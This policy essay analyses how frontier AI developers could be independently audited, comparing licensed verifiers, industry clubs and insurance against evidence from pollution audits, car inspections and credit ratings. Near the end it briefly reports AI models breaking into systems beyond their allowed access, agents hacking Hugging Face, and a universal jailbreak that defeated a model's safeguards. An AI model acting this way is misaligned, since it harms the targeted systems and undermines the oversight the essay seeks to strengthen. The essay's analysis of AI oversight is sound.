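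The enacted law can be seen as preparing for a requirement that may come later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that it was "the first step" towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement. Two weeks earlier, its trade association had opposed SB 813. The Business Software Alliance would reverse the law's order, first deciding which uses of AI need outside verification and then approving verifiers.

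If a legislature requires audits before there are competent auditors, developers will get reports of little value. California runs a different risk, that verifiers will not appear without customers. Specialists who can test a frontier model are expensive to hire, and few investors would pay for them in the hope that a later legislature makes verification compulsory.

### Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia

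Illinois was the first state to enact an audit requirement. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, makes companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

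The auditor gets access to whatever material it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any significant departures, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the safety rules. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

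This gives auditors the guaranteed customers that California's IVOs lack. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes no state licence for the auditors and no power to remove bad ones from the market. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI, though they are well established for company accounts. The auditors check whether a developer has written, published and followed its own safety framework, so a company that promises less can comply more easily. Under Hadfield and Clark's theory, the government would instead decide how much risk is acceptable.

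Connecticut is closer to the theory on licensing. Its SB 5 sets up a pilot programme for up to five IVOs from July 2027, six months before California must finish its criteria. The cap limits competition because it could exclude a newcomer with a better test, but this hardly matters yet for frontier AI, which has too few developers to keep five specialist verifiers busy. The pilot lets the state learn whether its officials can tell a good verifier from a bad one before companies rely on the result. Virginia has gone no further than a study, and Ohio's legislature has considered an IVO bill.

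TechNet objects that developers working across state lines could face several conflicting sets of best practice. Fathom hopes that states will recognise each other's verifiers, so that California's approval becomes a national standard by default. California's law allows for some of this, since its agency must try to avoid duplicate work, partly by accepting audits a company has already undergone to meet similar requirements elsewhere, provided they satisfy California's rules.

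The proposal closest to the original theory was a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules and discipline those that failed. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would check them twice a year with access to unredacted records and staff. The center would receive the results and could refer problems to the US Attorney General. The draft combines Illinois's mandatory verification with the licensing that California and Connecticut have begun. Verifiers would still measure developers largely against the act's requirements and the developers' own safety frameworks, and the act would set no limit on acceptable risk that every verifier had to enforce.

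## Whether a checker can be independent of the company that pays it

Under either design, frontier developers would fund the people who check them. Dues to a common body are harder to withdraw than fees to a chosen verifier, but companies can also influence a checker by selecting it, threatening to dismiss it, supplying its staff, or hiring them later.

### Four channels of dependence

INPO sends the inspection team, so a utility cannot pick its own inspectors, but the utilities as a group choose INPO's board. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would have only those three founders and would also decide which outside auditors qualify. Under California's law, each developer picks its own verifier. It can ask three approved verifiers how they would test its model and sign with the one whose plan looks least troublesome. The other two may conclude that they lost because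 their plans were more demanding.

The fewer companies pay a checker, the more damage one of them can do by leaving. If INPO's 26 members split its costs equally, it would lose about 4 per cent of its income when one left. With the same equal split, SAFA would lose a third if one of its three founders left, and a verifier with two clients would lose half if one did.

Leaving INPO is nearly impossible in practice, because a utility that did so would struggle to insure its reactors. SAFA's members could leave, though their reputations would suffer somewhat. A developer could switch from one licensed verifier to another, and under the voluntary scheme Fathom promotes, it could also choose to have no verifier.

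A developer can shut out a checker, even one it does not pay, by refusing it access to its models. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how Britain's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards on most subjects) and published the result. Taxpayers fund the institute, so OpenAI could not punish it by cutting a fee, but OpenAI could still decline to share its next model.

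Influence through staff is the hardest to prevent, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies they would inspect. INPO's borrowed inspectors go back to jobs at other utilities. Some candidates for SAFA's senior posts have closer ties to the industry. 李 lists Paul Christiano, who is on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the venture capitalist David Friedberg. Beth Barnes might end up advising the body that approves her own organisation, METR, which is an obvious applicant for SAFA's auditor qualification. A tester at a licensed verifier who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason not to antagonise it, and California's rules allow the move.

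Employees can also donate to a checker. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier audits, has received money from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026). Its founder, Miles Brundage, who once led policy work at OpenAI, says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, but current employees often own shares in their company, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a donor is worried or wants a lenient auditor.

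### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing these arrangements makes auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court had required high-risk plants there to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

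The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

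The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. They assigned each plant under the new rules an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

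Among plants that chose their auditors, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of these plants over the limit, while the repeat checks found 59 per cent over it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

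Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which all four economists belong, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is because accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut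 off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they cannot tell how much each part contributed, but they doubt that any single part would have been enough. Without repeat checks, an assigned auditor could still accept a bribe. Without assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because it brings in clients. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, against 14 per cent in the repeat checks, so some auditors still cheated. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the repeat checkers might begin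 to collude with the auditors over time.

A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. Checks on a frontier model are harder to repeat, but it would be possible for some tests. If the developer kept a copy of the exact version tested, another team could rerun the verifier's attempts to defeat the model's safeguards and compare the results. Repeating an interview would be much harder, because the engineer would already know the questions. The experiment also had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, far more than frontier AI has. A Gujarati auditor who lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but a frontier verifier has few other developers to turn to, so it has even more reason to keep its client happy.

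### Replacing the verifier with an insurer

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished in 2026, objects to licensed verifiers because a developer would typically choose and pay its own. Its targets include Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that succeeded the Great American AI Act draft in July. The essay appeared before California lawmakers passed the rewritten SB 813 and treats that bill as dead, but its criticism also applies to the enacted law.

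The proposed remedy is compulsory liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, much as it does a verifier, but an insurer that won business by skipping inspections would have to pay for any insured damage that resulted. Suppose a verifier and an insurer each receive $5 million a year from a developer, and both approve a model that goes on to cause $200 million of insured damage. The verifier might lose its licence after an investigation, but the insurer has to pay the $200 million.

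LawAI adds that insurers want to reduce risk before anything goes wrong, because lower risk lets them charge lower premiums and attract more customers. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive.

Insurance has its own weaknesses as a check on frontier AI. An insurer cannot lose more than it has, so if commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, as Trout estimates, they would have little more reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster than a $20 billion one. Insurers also pay only when the developer is legally liable, which is often unclear. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

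Insurers would also need someone to inspect the developers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers cannot see which models a customer runs or whether its claimed safety controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them. Compulsory insurance would therefore still depend on verifiers, but the insurer, not the developer, would hire them, which is a real improvement if the insurer stands to lose a lot of money.

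Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that the developers fund a mutual insurer to enforce standards and organise peer review of incidents. This resembles Trout's plan and would bring back joint ownership by the companies under inspection, but those companies would also share losses, which Trout considers an advantage of mutuals.

### Loosening the client's hold

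A government that wanted to keep licensed verifiers could assign them to companies, following Gujarat, which adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, after the experiment. J-PAL describes software that matches auditors to plants so that neither the auditors nor the officials can influence the choice. Plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed cost, but no longer choose the auditor.

Taking the choice of verifier away from officials matters in Washington as well. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. An agency that chose verifiers could send a friendly one to a president's ally and a hostile one to a critic. A random draw would make that harder, although the agency would still decide which verifiers were on the list.

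Assigning verifiers at random weakens the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, because a verifier that invented a faster or less intrusive test would win no extra clients. In Gujarat, the researchers could reward accuracy because they had repeat checks to compare with. An AI agency could pay extra for serious flaws that a second team confirmed, but this would favour tests that find flaws over those that give good evidence of safety. Some loss of competition is probably worth accepting for frontier developers, who are too few to sustain much of it anyway.

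Pooling fees would weaken the influence a company gains by paying its checker. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have each company put about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. At the spending levels the proposal assumes, a top company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, comparable to a large listed company's audit fees. The fund's independence would depend on who ran it. If the contributing developers appointed its managers, they would collectively choose their own checkers, as utilities do through INPO.

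A fixed term protects a verifier from being dismissed for an unwelcome finding, and compulsory rotation limits how friendly the verifier and the company become. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of rotation for company accountants when Congress was preparing the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation achieves little alone, because under Gujarat's three-year limit a plant that had to change auditors could hire another lenient one.

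Rotation would also be more burdensome in AI, where a new verifier might need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for work like this. A single three-year term that neither side could renew or cancel would remove the verifier's hope of renewal and fear of dismissal. But if only three verifiers were qualified, each would return to the same developer six years after leaving.

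American law also restricts what else accountants can sell to the companies they audit, because an auditor with a lucrative consulting contract has a second reason to keep the client happy. An AI verifier that had helped build a model's safeguards would have to judge its own work. A ban on such work would rule out part of the original proposal for regulatory markets, since Clark and Hadfield imagined drone regulators that also helped their clients train safer software. The ban would also deprive small verifiers of income while they had few audits to do.

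All of these rules are easier to apply when there are many verifiers. AVERI was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, about $460,000 per person per year, and had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. If a government disqualified everyone who had recently worked for or advised a developer, it might have nobody left to assign. It would do better to start by requiring disclosure of these ties and barring verifiers from checking models their staff had worked on, then tighten the rules as the pool grew.

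The industry-owned body needs a different remedy, because its members would control it more through the board than through individual contracts. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, recommends the history of international accounting standards as a model. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee that remained a club for about 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the board separated from the industry that funded it. Its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but have had no other power over it. SAFA could adopt this structure from the start, but its founders would have to give up control voluntarily, because no agency has leverage over them comparable to the SEC's over the accounting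 committee.

### The White House accord

In September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a current example of the client-pays model without licensing. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, the controls should stop models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Each company will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance.

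As of the first week of December, none of the six appears to have publicly named its auditor or described the terms of the contract. The published commitments leave those terms to each company, which can choose any auditor, set the fee and the length of the contract, and replace the auditor after a bad report. It can also offer the auditor other work or hire the auditor's staff.

The board committee could offer some protection if it hired the auditor and received the report directly. Otherwise the auditor would answer to the same executives who decide when to release a model. Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Emails showed that executives had asked for faster testing, which went ahead without the appropriate security checks. An auditor on a short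 contract with those executives would have had good reason to accept their timetable.

A weak audit might be worse than none if a company could use it to answer its critics. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Any of the six companies could address part of this criticism without waiting for a law, by publishing its auditor's name, the length of the contract and any other business it does with the auditor, and by promising to explain why if it dismisses the auditor. American listed companies already have to report a change of financial auditor and disclose any disagreement that preceded it.

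## Whether competition or common ownership makes checkers more lenient

Rules about fees, contracts and staff can protect a checker from pressure by a single company. They do less about pressure that builds across a whole industry. Verifiers notice which rivals are gaining clients, and members of an industry-owned peer review body learn how much criticism the others will tolerate. Standards can slip in both cases without bribes or threats.

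A verifier usually becomes lenient through small judgements. Suppose its testers find that an expert can get round a model's safeguards in three days. A strict verifier withholds approval until the developer fixes the flaw, while a lenient one lists it as a minor issue. Both decisions are defensible, but if developers keep moving to verifiers that call such flaws minor, the strict ones must relax their standards or lose the work.

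A club tends to settle on whatever its least willing important member will accept. Suppose two of SAFA's three founders wanted 30 days of testing for every new model, and the third refused more than ten. The other two could accept ten, or they could insist on 30 and risk losing that founder, along with some of the models that most need testing.

Companies that meet to discuss standards may also agree to keep them low. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen met and exchanged emails about the size of the tank that holds the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. A larger tank would have let their cars emit less but taken up luggage space, and they agreed on smaller ones. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. It did not fine Daimler, which had reported the arrangement.

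Members of a club also have a reason to leave the policing to others. If one company spends time and goodwill getting a careless member to improve, all the members gain in reputation, including those that did nothing. Economists call this free riding, and companies outside the club can do it too. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

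### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each client is worth $10 million in profit to a verifier over the life of its licence. The verifier finds a serious flaw in one client's model, and the client will leave if the verifier reports it. Staying quiet keeps the $10 million but risks the licence. With ten clients, the licence is worth $100 million, so leniency is more profitable than reporting only if the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. With two clients, the licence is worth $20 million, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

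Leniency is more profitable for a verifier than strictness when *k* × *V* is greater than *q* × (*N* × *V* + *F*). Here *N* is the number of clients, *k* is the number that would leave a strict verifier, *V* is the profit from each client, *q* is the chance that the government discovers the leniency and withdraws the licence, and *F* is any additional fine.

| Clients | Clients that would leave a strict verifier | Fine | Chance of exposure needed to keep the verifier strict |
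|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | None | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | None | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | None | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | $80 million | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | $80 million | 20% |

If both clients of a two-client verifier would leave if it were strict, it would have no business to protect by staying strict, so the threat of losing its licence would not deter it from leniency. A large fine would, but only if the verifier could pay it. An $80 million fine would bankrupt a non-profit the size of AVERI but cost it little more than losing its licence would. Officials may also hesitate to withdraw licences. If they did so in only half of the cases of leniency they discovered, a verifier with two clients, one of them threatening to leave, would stay strict only if discovery were certain.

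For the club, suppose a rival has a hidden fault with a 4 per cent chance of causing a serious accident this year. The accident would cost the industry $12 billion in lost business and new restrictions, or $2 billion for each of six members, so the fault costs each member an expected $80 million. Pressing for a thorough review of the rival costs a member $10 million, mostly because it can expect closer scrutiny in return. If the review has a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault, and the rival has a 50 per cent chance of fixing it once told, pressing cuts the member's expected loss by a quarter, or $20 million, so the member presses.

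| Change to the example | Value of pressing to one member | Does it press? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | Yes |
| 24 members share the damage, instead of six | $5 million | No |
| The review finds the fault only 10% of the time | $4 million | No |
| The rival can ignore the findings, and fixes the fault only 10% of the time | $4 million | No |
| The club can suspend members, so the rival always fixes what the review finds | $40 million | Yes |
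| An accident would also bring the member $1.5 billion of the rival's business | $5 million | No |

With 24 members, pressing would save them $120 million in total, twelve times its cost, but none of them would do it. A smaller industry therefore makes a club stricter and a verifier more lenient. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that in a small group, one or two members are more likely to value the common benefit enough to pay more than their share of the cost.

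INPO has 26 members and avoided this problem partly because one nuclear accident can idle every owner's reactors, however many owners there are.

### Evidence from car tests

Most American states that test cars for pollution license private garages to do it, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test centres in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and those who left took their repair business elsewhere too.

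Garages passed 93 per cent of cars on average, and each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. That is about one more pass for every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect is small, but several details suggest that competition caused it. Test centres that served only their own fleets, such as a police department's, did not respond to nearby rivals. The effect appeared almost entirely in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to cheat. New garages, which had to build a customer base, responded much more strongly than established ones.

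New York could already revoke licences, the threat that the verifier design relies on. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, including at least one at every test centre. It revoked 66 licences, fewer than one in 100, and suspended 109 more.

The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. About half of the 50-odd local markets had a single testing company, and the government added a competitor in 13 markets. This raised the emissions pass rate at the existing stations from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent, so they rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in those areas rose by about 20 per cent.

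Pass rates rose most where a monopoly gained its first competitor, and later entrants added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains why the American figures are small, because New York's market was already crowded. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, they also found almost no effect, although other evidence showed cheating there. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before a new rival opened, which suggests that existing stations were already building a reputation for easy passes.

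In their theory, two competing stations end up either both honest or both lenient, because a station gains more from leniency when its rival is lenient too. Both would do better if both stayed honest, since they share the same drivers either way, but the Chilean stations did not manage this. The economists recommend a single station per area, chosen by public tender, so that companies compete once for the contract instead of every day for drivers.

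This is bad news for licensed AI verifiers, because frontier AI would probably support only two or three of them, and the largest change in Chile came with the second competitor. But the comparison is limited because drivers suffer little from their own exhaust, whereas a developer would suffer some of the damage from its own model's accident. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents when competition arrived, perhaps because drivers still learned about faulty brakes from lenient inspections and repaired them later. A developer might similarly fix a flaw that its verifier noticed but let pass, at least if the repair did not delay the launch.

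### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, began to grow in the 1990s. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Its share of corporate bond ratings rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, for example, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, sea and road transport. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed across industries as Fitch's share changed.

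Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less useful for predicting bond prices and defaults. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations. Defaults were no harder to predict from ordinary accounting figures in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Most companies also could not shop for a more lenient agency, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays. Becker and Milbourn conclude that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and that competition reduced those profits. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does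 Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, later re-examined the effect of Fitch's share in the same market. Becker and Milbourn's result is open to the objection that industries where Fitch grew may differ in ways that statistical controls miss.

Competition does not always lower quality. When S&P began rating insurance companies in competition with a single established agency, ratings became more informative, according to research that Becker and Milbourn cite. Other research they cite found that competition among stock analysts had good effects. Investors pay for the analysts' forecasts they use, and everyone soon learns whether a forecast was right. Companies pay for their own bond ratings, though, and a rating may take 10 or 20 years to prove wrong. AI verifiers would also be paid by the companies they judge, and they would get even less feedback on rare catastrophes.

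### The breast implants that passed inspection

In Europe, makers of medical devices choose among private certifiers called notified bodies, which national governments approve. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified its manufacturing system for years while PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that too many implants were rupturing. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

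In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices themselves, although they had to act on any evidence that a device might break the rules. The case shows how low a certifier's risk of exposure can be when its mistakes come to light only through injured patients. It does not show that competition made TÜV Rheinland lenient, because a monopoly that announced its visits could also have missed the fraud.

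### A club without penalties

The best-studied industry club outside nuclear power is Responsible Care, which American chemical companies set up in October 1989. The deadly gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, five years earlier had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's trade association made all its members adopt the programme's six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices.

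The codes required companies to have certain procedures but let them decide what results to aim for. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

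King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. To compare members with non-members fairly, they calculated the normal emissions for a plant of each one's size and product type.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped, since members improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations members improved more slowly, but King and Lenox warn against making too much of this, because the result disappeared when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Their calculations also explained only a small part of the variation between plants.

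King and Lenox describe how a club can act as a smokescreen. If every company displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell the worst from the best, so a poor performer gains protection by joining. INPO also works confidentially, but they report that it has twice given its assessment of a plant to the nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

Later research on accidents is more favourable to the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Another statistical method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), by the same two economists, found that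 membership made a plant about 15 per cent more polluting for its level of production.

Both results fit the club's incentives. An explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, so members have a reason to prevent one another's accidents. Few people notice routine emissions, and even fewer blame other companies for them. By the same reasoning, an AI club might work hard to prevent a spectacular disaster but do much less to prevent fraud or other harm that builds up slowly.

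From 2005 the association made its members hire outside certifiers, which seemed to fix the programme's main weakness. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. This may be because a company could have every procedure the codes required and still pollute as much as before.

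The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. The figures include no comparison with non-members, so they do not settle the matter.

This history should worry the companies that signed the White House accord, because each is writing its own standards and hiring an outside auditor to check them. Andrew King, one of the two researchers behind the 2000 study, later reached a more hopeful conclusion from research on several industries. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or a threat of government regulation. Responsible Care added impartial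 checks in 2005, but its codes still set no results for companies to achieve.

### Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough

Hadfield and Clark would answer the evidence from car tests and credit ratings by pointing out that a verifier that relaxed its tests to win one client would risk losing its licence, and therefore all its clients.

Research on government debt ratings gives this some support. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers four agencies between 2000 and 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share. But stricter regulation weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

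How the government pays or punishes verifiers matters as much as whether it licenses them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a regulatory market in which AI companies race for a large prize and can move faster by skipping safety work. Each private regulator chooses whether to pay for good detection tools, and the companies see its choice before they decide how careful to be.

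Good tools are expensive, so regulators do without them unless the government pays. A flat payment per company does not help, because the government cannot tell a good regulator from a bad one. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails, because companies behave well under a capable regulator, which then earns no bounties and can no longer afford the tools. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. Like withdrawing a licence, this penalises regulators for their failures, and it too depends on a government that can find what they missed.

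The model favors regulatory markets in one respect, because it matches companies with regulators and so a company cannot leave a strict regulator for a more lenient one. It also assumes 50 companies and 50 regulators, while frontier AI has far fewer of each. Fathom reported after its February 2026 workshop that demand for independent verification was still too weak and that investors were reluctant to fund it.

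A race to release makes the shortage of clients worse. If every developer fears losing its lead, they will all want quick approval, and a strict verifier could lose all its clients at once. Under a voluntary scheme such as California's, developers could also drop verification altogether. The threat of losing its licence would then do little to keep a verifier strict, as in the example where both clients would leave. Compulsory verification would stop developers from dropping out, but they could still switch verifiers unless verifiers were assigned, as in the Gujarat experiment.

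### Whether a shared fate is enough

Supporters of peer review reply that AI companies have a financial reason to police one another, as Rees argued about nuclear operators. The chemical industry's accident record suggests that this can work for dangers that would hurt everyone. The small number of frontier developers also helps, because each would bear a large share of the damage.

A race makes it more expensive to press a rival. In the example, pressing cost a member $10 million. If the rival retaliated with a tough review that delayed the member's next model by a month, the cost might be $50 million. Pressing is worth $40 million even in a club that can force every repair, so the member would keep quiet.

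Companies that review each other's models have a selfish reason to be strict, since finding a fault in a competitor's model might delay it. But two companies that can each delay the other by a month also have good reason to be lenient, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a clean review reflected leniency or a sound model.

A successful industry club may also weaken the shared risk that led companies to form it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm decreased once the industry had a self-regulatory program, Responsible Care. Some of the decrease may reflect better public relations, since the evidence on whether the program improved safety is mixed. An AI club that reassured the public without making its members safer would give them less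 reason to watch one another.

The remedy is to have someone other than a firm's competitors decide whether to press it, as FINRA does by having its own staff conduct inspections under the SEC's supervision.

Barahona and colleagues' proposal for car tests would combine features of the two designs. Frontier AI could have a single verifier, as it would under a club, but the government would choose it by tender for a fixed term. Developers could not press a verifier by threatening to switch to another, and no developer would have to confront a rival. However, there would be no second verifier's results for comparison. Chilean officials can notice when one area passes far more cars than its neighbours, but a government with one AI verifier would need its own testers to repeat some of the work.

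## Which checker could understand a frontier model well enough to judge it

A strict, independent checker can still pass a dangerous model if it does not know where to look. Anthropic had full access and good reason to be thorough when it searched its records in July 2026 and found the three break-ins by its models. In August, while collecting records to share with the non-profit evaluator METR, it came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

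### What a competent check needs

A checker needs access to the model with its safeguards off as well as on, because a thief or a careless employee might run it without them. It also needs the company's internal records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, based on the company's own disclosures, that Anthropic's filters against helping people make biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A tester who used only the public product could not have discovered this.

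Reading such records takes a lot of computing power. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, the logs of what its models had done in tests and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic had its model Claude review them. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. An outside checker would also have to use an AI model, and if it used Claude, it would be relying on the system it was checking. It could use another company's model instead if Anthropic let a competitor's system read its records.

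Specialists have to keep inventing harder tests. MirrorCode, a test that METR (2026) built with the research group Epoch AI, requires an AI agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can already complete versions of the test that would take a person weeks.

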